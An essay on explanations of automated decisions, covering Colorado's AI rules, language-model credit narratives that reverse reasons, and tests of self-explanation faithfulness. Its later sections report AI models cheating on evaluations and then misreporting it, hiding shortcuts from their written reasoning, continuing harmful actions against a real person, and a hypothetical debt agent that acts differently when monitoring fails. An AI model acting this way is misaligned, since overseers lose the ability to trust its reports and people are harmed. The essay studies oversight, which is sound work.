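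It is unclear how much of this survived. The Department revised the draft on October 6, and legal commentators disagree about the result. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department removed the separate duty to give principal reasons but left the term in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) lists principal reasons among the required contents of a notice under the same draft. The Department adopted the final rules on November 19. A summary of them in the National Law Review (2026) covers disclosure, data correction, human review and record-keeping but does not mention principal reasons.

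This uncertainty matters less than it seems for most people refused a loan, because they still get the principal reasons under federal law. Lenders can use the federal notice to meet Colorado's disclosure duty if they add what the state requires. Colorado's law helps these applicants mainly through the rights that follow the notice.

As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, the right to correct data covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have another person's debt removed from their record, but can't demand a different score because the model gives too much weight to a debt they do owe. To challenge that weight, they need the human review.

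Under the October draft, the reviewer needed the authority to overturn the decision and had to consider the main evidence and the person's circumstances. Another automated system couldn't do the review. Such a review might have caught the refusals in the FCA's experiment that ignored a very high income. But companies have to offer a review only where it is commercially reasonable, given the cost, the possible harm and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to offer one on these grounds must support that choice with specific evidence.

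California's rules, which start on the same day, provide more information about the calculation. People can ask how the system processed their data, including its parameters and its output for them. But the rules cover only systems that replace or nearly replace human decision-making, while Colorado's also cover systems that assist a person.

None of these rights would expose the disparity between the two ethnic groups in the example. A refused applicant from group B could ask for the data and find that it correctly records a recent move. A human reviewer would look at one file, see an accurate reason and perhaps make an exception. The August draft allowed but didn't require companies to publish overall results, such as the share of people who received each of the most common outputs, and those figures wouldn't show results by group.

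The state's 2024 law came closer to addressing this problem. It required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new act dropped the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of care to focus on disclosure. Existing discrimination law still applies, and companies must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years, but someone has to suspect a disparity before they have a reason to look for it.

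Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, may delay or prevent enforcement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about December 17, to ask a federal court to block the act. By court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

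## When a language model writes the explanation

European law and Colorado's new act both require explanations that ordinary people can follow. Language models write plain prose quickly and cheaply, so a lender might use one to turn the numbers behind a refusal into a paragraph for the applicant. Language models also make decisions, such as which job applicants to shortlist, and will explain them when asked. How far a reader can trust either explanation depends on how it is connected to the computation that produced the decision.

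| Kind of text | What made the decision | What connects the text to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Generated narrative | A separate model, such as a credit model | The attributions in the prompt, which a program can compare with each statement |
| Self-explanation | The language model that writes the text | No fixed link, because the model composes the text as one more answer |
| Visible reasoning | The language model that writes the text | The text feeds into the answer, but the model can also compute things it never writes down |

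### From attributions to prose

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that writes credit narratives and compared one of the narratives with the numbers it was based on. They built their credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. For each applicant, the system combines SHAP and LIME attributions and passes the four largest, with their signs, to phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. The prompt also includes the applicant's details and estimated risk, along with an instruction to write two or three sentences on how at least three named factors change that risk.

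The applicant in this case was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default.

| Factor | Effect on risk in the attributions | Effect on risk in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises it | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises it | Raises it |
| Venture purpose | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Income | Lowers it | Raises it |
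| Age | Lowers it | Raises it |

Three of the four directions in the narrative are wrong. It also omits the loan amount, which had an attribution about three times the next largest and is the obvious worry when someone asks to borrow a full year's income. It mentions age, which was not among the four factors supplied. Yet the text is fluent and gets the overall level of risk right, so a busy loan officer would probably accept it.

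Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on general expectations about credit, such as the belief that ventures are speculative and young borrowers are risky, instead of the numbers. That can't explain the error about income, because their own list of these expectations includes the belief that high income is good. Another explanation fits all three errors. The prompt labelled the applicant high risk, and the model may have presented whatever facts it mentioned as reasons for that label.

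One narrative can't establish the cause or, as Pratama and Tseng stress, a failure rate. Phi-2 is also far weaker than the models a bank could use today. But the case shows that careful instructions are not enough, and it suggests a simple remedy. A program can check that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each factor's stated direction matches the sign of its attribution, and that the largest factor appears. If a text fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead. These checks would have blocked this narrative, though a text could pass them all and still contain an invented explanation of why a factor matters.

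A narrative that matches the attributions perfectly also has the same gaps. In this credit model, past default ranked 16th of 17 features because the loan grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. An accurate narrative would therefore mention the grade but not the default reflected in it.

### With and without the ranking

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, distinguished repeating a ranking of features from working one out. They trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model (XGBoost) on 39,239 loans with 24 features, and used 500 test cases. When the prompt contained the ranking, three commercial language models reproduced it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, which was writing "2 Months" instead of "2 Years" in a feature name.

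This test was easy because the language models only had to list feature names. They did not have to say whether each feature raised or lowered the risk, which is what phi-2 got wrong.

The results were very different when the prompt gave the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the outcome of the loan, but no ranking. The table shows the average share of the credit model's top four features that each language model named. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average of 17%.

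| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, the language models did about as well as random picks or worse. They could only guess from general ideas about credit, since nothing in the prompt showed how the credit model worked, whereas the language models in Arunkumar V's study of benefit refusals had the complete rules. Two worked examples helped more with the logistic regression, which uses the same weights for everyone, than with XGBoost, where a feature's effect can vary from person to person.

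The figures for logistic regression may somewhat understate how well the language model did. Geng and colleagues ranked features by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value, without comparing the applicant with others, so a language model that ranked features by how unusual the applicant's values were could reasonably produce a different order. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this. A newer language model would write better prose but would still lack the same information, and a lender that asked it for the principal reasons would be sending applicants guesses.

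### Errors that fall unevenly

The best evidence on error rates comes from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026). They trained models on four public datasets about German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students, and selected 100 people with an unfavourable result from each. For each person, five language models each wrote a narrative of up to 250 words from the person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model then extracted the claims to compare them with the prompt. A manual check of 100 narratives found that it had extracted the claims completely correctly in 94.

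| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Larger models are clearly better, but a small error rate per feature adds up. With three features per narrative, 98.6% accuracy on direction means that as many as 4 letters in 100 contain a reversed reason. At that rate, a lender that sent 100,000 letters could misinform about 4,000 people.

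In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, which supports the second explanation of phi-2's mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. That sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly.

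Some of these errors begin before the language model writes anything. The researchers picked the three features with the largest SHAP values and ignored the sign, as the weaker tools in the FinRegLab and Stanford study did. For a third of the school pupils, all three features pointed towards passing, so the model had to explain a bad result using only factors in the pupil's favour. The two Mistral models sometimes invented a problem, such as telling pupils who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A lender would avoid this by giving the model only the features that hurt the applicant.

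The errors didn't affect all groups equally. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 narratives. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of men and only 37% of women. Young employees were affected in the same way, and changing their stated age in the prompt made no difference. The cause was their experience, so hiding age or sex from the language model wouldn't help.

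Other differences did come from the label. The researchers wrote each prompt in three versions, which disclosed, withheld or changed attributes such as race and sex. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections by a hypothetical law school, 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate from 38% to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space, and narratives for non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important features when the prompt disclosed race, compared with 28% when it didn't.

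Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy, 34 in what the narratives covered and 6 in tone. None of the accuracy differences came from the two most accurate models, but half of the coverage differences came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate on direction. Choosing a more accurate model and withholding protected attributes therefore solve different problems.

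American lenders can avoid giving a reason backwards by using phrases such as "length of employment", which omit whether the value was too high or too low. A language model that turns such a phrase into a sentence adds that detail, which is what the applicant most wants to know, and the lender then has to check it.

### When a model explains its own decision

When a language model refuses an application and then explains why, there is no list of attributions to check the explanation against. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting words that fit what came before. The explanation may draw on whatever produced the refusal, or it may be the reason people usually give for similar refusals. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers genuine introspection unlikely and warns that models can produce coherent but misleading reasons, for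 instance to please the user.

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own decision by changing the factor it cites and asking the model again. If the explanation for a denial is low income, they can raise the income and see whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports checks of this kind. The results depended heavily on the model and the task, so success on one task gave little assurance about another.

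Rastogi (2026) made the test stricter in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates are possible answers to factual questions, each with a short profile. A model picks one, then names the rival it ruled out and the fact missing from that rival's profile. Rastogi adds that fact to the profile and asks again.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence saying the director died in 2010, which supplied the missing information. The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

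The overall results were less clear. Each comparison in the table counts the cases in which only one of two edits moved the model's choice to the edited candidate. The last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the rejected profile: three models, four candidates | 25 | 7 | Yes |
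| The same with three other models | 10 | 6 | No |
| The same with the original models and six candidates | 32 | 15 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence in the rejected profile or in one the model hadn't mentioned: original models, six candidates | 36 | 9 | Yes |

The first row is evidence that the stated reasons had some influence on the decisions. But it covers about 380 cases, and in more than nine out of ten the two edits had the same effect. The missing facts also read more naturally in the profiles than the irrelevant sentences did, and the difference in effect was no longer significant when Rastogi compared only the best-matched third of cases.

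The strongest result, which is unrelated to the reasons, is that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected profile. This is probably because the candidate a model explicitly rules out is usually its second choice, so any disturbance can change the outcome. A tester who added the missing fact without also trying an irrelevant sentence would have attributed some of that effect to the explanation.

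A simpler check cast more doubt on the explanations. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact described as missing. A reader can reject such an explanation by checking the profile, without running an experiment. All the models in the study were small, and larger ones may make this mistake less often.

Leading models can fail edit tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a target outside its task. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model justified continuing on the grounds that the target was simulated. AISI repeatedly edited the summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person, but the model continued at the same rate. It may have disbelieved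 the edits, but that is less plausible in the cases where it agreed that the action would be harmful and then went ahead.

### Predicting new answers

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Dana, the applicant with four recent inquiries, couldn't tell from her notice whether three would have been few enough. If a self-explanation lets its reader answer questions like hers, it contains information about how the model decides.

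Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar record that differed in at most two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

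$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the share of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10/30, or a third of the possible improvement. An explanation that allowed perfect prediction would score 1, and one that made predictions worse would have a negative score.

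Across 7,000 pairs of records, every model's explanations improved predictions. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative, but these gains are averages across topics. The gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its own answer with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

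| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, which suggests that they contain something an outsider can't infer from the answer. But the outsider's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The predictors therefore learned mostly how a capable language model would probably handle such a case, and little that was specific to the model that made the decision.

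Part of the remaining shortfall is due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises earlier tests for ignoring this. Rastogi made the models always pick the most probable next word, and no choice changed in 1,264 repeats of the unedited question. Mayne and colleagues instead estimated the best score anyone could achieve. For one Qwen model the ceiling was 78% and the actual gain 36%, and for one Gemma model they were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall for both models.

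Some explanations misled the predictors. For between 5% and 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose to let the car continue, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer into the men. A reader of the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again, and would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

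That example resembles a lender hiding discrimination behind a neutral reason, but it wasn't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were the most likely to make an explanation misleading, while changes in sex, race and age had no special effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant features.

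They also point out that the models in these tests had no clear incentive to misreport. AISI's tests of cheating, in which a model breaks the rules of a task to finish it, come closer to a situation with such an incentive. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five models cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but records of their actions were much better evidence of what they had done than their own accounts.

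### What visible reasoning leaves out

A model's visible reasoning is more closely connected to its answer than an explanation written afterwards. The model computes each new word partly from the words before it, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on their written steps. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that watching a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

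A language model does a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and it does not have to write down everything that affects its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested this by giving two models questions with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

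In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers, and often justified them with false arguments instead of mentioning the hints.

An omitted hint and an invented argument are different faults. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a lie, but a weaker defense of the reasoning as an explanation. If a hint changed the answer, it was a principal reason for that answer, and a lender that left such a reason off a notice would break the law even if the rest of the notice were true.

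The 25% and 39% figures describe models from early 2025. Repeating the test on current models would reveal less because, as Mayne and colleagues note, newer models are less often swayed by planted hints, which leaves fewer cases in which to check whether they mention the hints. In AISI's more recent cheating tests, some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the step in which they broke the rules. When these models did consider whether an action was cheating, they took it anyway.

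### How training changes the text

Developers can accidentally make visible reasoning less reliable. During training, a model tries many solutions and a scoring system rewards the good ones, but some models learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, not used for any of its products, in which Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

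| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the comparison is between only two small runs.

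Avoiding penalties for what a model writes while it reasons may not be enough to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines the harm from badly designed rewards and lists several other threats. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards only the answer can still change the written reasoning. Another is a design in which models reason in internal numbers instead of readable text.

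Another cause may be that models are getting better. OpenAI reports that researchers at the company and elsewhere worry that visible reasoning may become less useful for monitoring if developers change how they train models, or even if they just keep scaling them up. A stronger model might be able to do more of a task without writing anything down. That would be compatible with larger models following their written steps more, since a model may rely on the steps it writes and still need fewer of them. This cause is harder to remove than the grading of reasoning, because developers are unlikely to stop improving their models. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reports that when its Astra model misbehaves, the model's reasoning already contains less evidence of the misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did.

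The AISI report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine the wider problem of how well today's oversight methods would continue to work as models become more capable, and what could weaken them.

When a language model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text must contain at least part of the reasoning that led to the answer. But a capable model can probably weigh twenty facts about a loan applicant without doing so, and it might decide to refuse the loan before it writes anything. Its written reasoning would then be no more closely tied to the decision than an explanation written afterwards.

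## Can simplified explanations make advanced AI transparent?

People seldom learn everything behind a decision that affects them, and they often accept a short explanation from a doctor, a manager or a bank. This suggests an argument that short explanations could also make advanced AI systems transparent:

1. People and institutions give incomplete reasons for their decisions, and we accept them.
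2. Incomplete reasons have proved useful in credit.
3. An advanced AI system could give such reasons and also answer follow-up questions.
4. Simplified explanations can therefore make an advanced AI system transparent.

Suppose a bank puts an AI agent, a language model that takes actions on its own, in charge of its overdue loans for a year. The agent reads account records, writes to borrowers, agrees on repayment plans and decides which debts to sell to a collection company. It gives up to four reasons for each action and answers questions about them. A borrower wants to know why the agent sold her debt, while the bank's managers want to know whether it will ever do something they would forbid. The argument that simplified explanations make the agent transparent is much stronger for the borrower's question than for the managers'.

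### The reasons people give

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators apply a double standard to algorithms and people, because human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds of meeting him. A judge can state how much weight each factor had in a sentencing decision, but nobody can observe how the judge arrived at those weights. People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards without realising it.

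We nevertheless find human reasons useful. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends don't ask how her neurons produced that decision. People usually explain a choice by naming one factor out of three or four and briefly defending it. Zerilli and colleagues want AI explanations at the same level. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that he would have got the cheapest price if 10% or less of his driving had been at night. They disagree with a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that AI should not be used for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could explain them fully. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

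In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies that people tend to act consistently with the reasons they give. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has made a commitment. If she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next week, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She therefore has an incentive to base later decisions on candidates' experience, even if she rejected the first one for another reason.

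The evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly gave them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Those reasons may still have value, because participants kept choosing the face they had defended when the researchers later showed them the same pair. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the switched opinions persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

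This does distinguish people from a tool such as LIME, which has no influence on the model it describes. But the commitment helps future applicants, not the one who received the false reason. Peters also takes the rarity of accusations of inconsistency as evidence that people mostly live up to the reasons they give. That evidence is weak in lending, where a refused applicant sees only one decision.

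Peters was writing about a separate program that explains a model. A language model that explains itself is an intermediate case, because its explanation stays in the conversation and can influence what it does next. This influence normally ends with the conversation, although a developer could store the stated reasons or train the model to follow them. Without such measures, a borrower given a reason phrased like a person's may wrongly assume that the model is committed to it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) similarly warns that treating the output of explanation methods as reasons could lead people to rely on a system too much.

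Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends a higher standard for AI even if it is already as transparent as people, because of what the hidden part might contain. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike and we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in a familiar way, while a model may disadvantage a group in a new way that nobody thinks to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard.

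Hill calls human opacity "safe", which is too generous given how much fraud and abuse people commit, but institutions have had centuries to develop audits, appeals and separation of duties against familiar human faults. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines need no incentives to behave well because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. That was more plausible in 2018. Developers now train language models with rewards, and some models have learned to take forbidden shortcuts to earn them. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, so their defence of equal treatment may not extend to very advanced systems.

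Trust can be reasonable without full transparency. Peters (2024) notes in *Living with Uncertainty* that nobody can guarantee that a human scientist who classifies data has used only the relevant features, yet it can be reasonable to trust that scientist. We can accept incomplete reasons from people partly because we already know a lot about how people behave, but we know much less about how a new AI system will behave.

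### Useful for what?

Short lists of reasons are useful in credit because they can be accurate and give enough information for a particular task, such as finding a false entry in a credit report.

The managers are asking about oversight, which requires them to anticipate what the agent would do in new situations and to notice a problem in time to stop it. Credit notices alone have never made this possible, and regulators and courts have had to examine more than the notices themselves. Experience with credit shows that short reasons can be a useful part of oversight, but not that they could replace the rest of it.

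Zerilli and colleagues likewise point out that an explanation can be adequate for its intended audience and "totally inadequate" for others. For high-stakes decisions, they also want regular independent reviews of how well a system performs and, in some cases, certification. So although they defend simple explanations, they would not rely on explanations alone to oversee the bank's agent.

### Asking follow-up questions

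An explanation that people can ask questions about avoids many of the faults of a printed notice. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through conversation. The model would work out what the listener knows, correct misunderstandings and volunteer information, as a good teacher does. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some of the concepts behind the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Kim and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a version of the program that could find the limits of a player's understanding and design puzzles to extend it.

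The same approach could fill most of the gaps in a denial notice. Dana, the office worker with four recent inquiries, could ask whether three would have been few enough, or whether the lender penalises seasonal workers. If the answers were true, a few questions would let her tell apart two lenders that send identical notices. This is the best reason to expect more from an advanced system than from a list of phrases.

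The answers still depend on which questions people ask. If no manager thinks to ask how the agent treats borrowers who complain, the subject may never come up. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path a conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce. Two auditors could question the same agent and get different accounts of it. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end that people can share and criticise. This would give both auditors something to compare, but the summary would be another simplified explanation from the same model.

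Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in deceptive models, which makes it less suitable where safety is at stake. They also argue that a deceptive model would find it hard to stay consistent through long questioning. Such questioning may expose a weak deceiver, but a more capable model would probably contradict itself less often. A model could also give consistent but wrong answers about itself without trying to deceive, and tests have already found self-explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

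### Four differences from credit scoring

A credit model's features have names before training starts, and "number of recent inquiries" means the same to the lender, the credit bureau and the applicant. But the bank's agent reads letters and account notes, and its actions may depend largely on concepts it formed during training. Some of these will match familiar ideas, such as "this borrower is about to pay", but others may have no exact word. For those, Kim and colleagues describe a method that adds new words to a model's vocabulary, such as a word for what the model treats as a good answer.

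This is a difference of degree, since neural networks for credit scoring also combine their inputs in ways that nobody has named. Coarse descriptions are not always bad. Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that engineers can model fluid flow without mentioning molecules. Such simplifications are safe to use because their limits are known, but the limits of a familiar word for one of the agent's concepts may not be.

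The agent also takes a long series of actions, while a denial notice explains one decision. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and a manager needs 20 seconds to read each explanation, reading one day's explanations takes about 56 hours. The actions can also affect one another. Suppose the agent offers shorter repayment plans in one district because of past defaults there. The shorter plans lead to more missed payments, which lead the agent to sell more of the district's debts. Every explanation is true, but none of them shows that the agent helped cause the missed payments. Denial notices have the same limit to a lesser degree, since a lender can send hundreds of accurate notices and still have a disparity that none of them shows.

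An examiner with access to a credit model can change one number in an applicant's record and run the model again. If the bank keeps a copy of the agent's model and everything it had read, the examiner can run a similar test on the agent, such as deleting a borrower's complaint from the file to see whether it still sells the debt. But the examiner can only guess how the borrower would have replied to a different letter. Rare events are even harder to recreate, such as a week in which the monitoring system fails and the agent has unusual freedom. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. The difference from credit scoring is small for short tasks with a complete record, but examiners have nothing to rerun for situations that have never occurred.

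The last difference is that a language model can adapt its explanation to the reader, while a Shapley value comes from a formula that gives the same result whoever reads it. Developers commonly train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. If people are most satisfied with an explanation that makes them worse at spotting errors, as in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, training on their ratings would teach a model to give that explanation. Sarkar imagines a recommendation system that learns to keep people using it by adapting its explanations to them. Knowing the listener would help a model teach well, but it would also help the model tailor explanations for this purpose.

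Lenders also have an incentive to choose flattering explanations, but they have to choose a method, and a regulator can ask them to justify that choice. Training can push an AI model towards pleasing explanations without anyone intending it. This comes closest to a difference in kind between the two cases, because the model produces the main evidence about itself.

### Two systems that explain themselves identically

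Two hypothetical agents, P and Q, sell debts for a bank. In every case that anyone has examined, both sold a debt only after three missed payments and two unanswered letters. P always follows this rule, but when the bank's monitoring fails, Q also sells the debts of borrowers who have complained about the bank. Both agents explain each sale in exactly the same words.

The managers can't tell from the explanations which agent they have. Collecting more of the existing explanations would help with the two credit models that refused Dana, but not here, because P and Q give the same ones in every examined case. Follow-up questions don't help either if both agents answer them identically, for example by denying that complaints ever matter.

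Q doesn't have to be deceptive. Peters describes a model that uses ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and a separate program that attributes those predictions to age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts the model's output fairly well, but it fails for people whose age and ethnicity suggest different predictions.

One could object that this proves too much, since a trusted colleague might also behave differently when nobody is watching. That is true, but we have other evidence about colleagues, including long experience of people in similar jobs. Testing also provides evidence about AI. Suppose the managers check 10,000 randomly chosen actions and find none that conflicts with its explanation. The highest rate of conflict *p* that is compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

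$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0003$$

At 10,000 actions a day, that still allows three conflicting actions. The calculation puts an upper bound on how often the agent departs from its explanations, but not on how much harm those departures do. It also holds only if the future resembles the sample, and Q behaves differently in a situation that the sample doesn't contain.

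Explanations can still provide some evidence if agents like Q tend to reveal what they are. Suppose the managers think there is a 1 in 100 chance they have a Q. If half of all Qs would contradict themselves under questioning and no P would, a clean interview lowers the chance to about 1 in 200. If every Q would pass, the chance stays at 1 in 100 however long the interview lasts. The value of the explanations therefore depends on how often a bad system would explain itself differently from a good one, which the managers can't learn from the explanations alone.

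### Complete access to the weights

At the opposite extreme, the bank could give examiners the agent's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable*, led to an exchange about whether this would be enough. The post argues that most efforts to explain AI are pointless because the true explanation is often too complex. In its loan example, a model uses terabytes of data about a man called Steve to set his maximum loan at $14,200, and no single fact accounts for the figure.

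A commenter asked whether two advanced AI systems with complete access to each other's workings could discover that one was secretly planning to break a deal. The post's author thought so, arguing that anyone with full access to an algorithm could learn anything about it, because a decision to cheat must be stored somewhere in its parameters. The commenter replied that full access guarantees only that an examiner with enough computing power can run a copy on one particular history of inputs and see what the system does.

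The commenter gave three reasons why this doesn't reveal a plan to cheat. First, the examiner may lack the computing power, even in principle if each system's choice depends on a prediction of the other's. Second, the examiner cares about a vast range of possible futures, not one history, and may be unable to define that range. Third, "cheating" covers many actions, and nobody has a definition precise enough for a program to check, especially if cheating depends on long-term results. The author agreed that running the system answers only specific questions about its output, and thought the two were partly using words differently.

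The commenter has the better argument. A computer that ran a billion records per second would need more than 3,000 years to try all 10²⁰ possible records for even a modest credit model. A points table shows how every record scores without anyone having to try them all, but the weights of a neural network do not.

Physics has a similar problem. Newton's equations describe exactly how three bodies attract one another, but, as Sarkar notes, no general formula gives their future positions, so physicists have to calculate their paths step by step. The training data wouldn't make a model transparent either. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

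People might not understand even a much simpler system. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, describes a hypothetical world in which every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers could then find the smallest possible circuit for planning the shortest route through many cities, but they would have "no clue why that circuit works". The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that they could also find the shortest proof that the circuit does what they want, though they might not understand that proof either.

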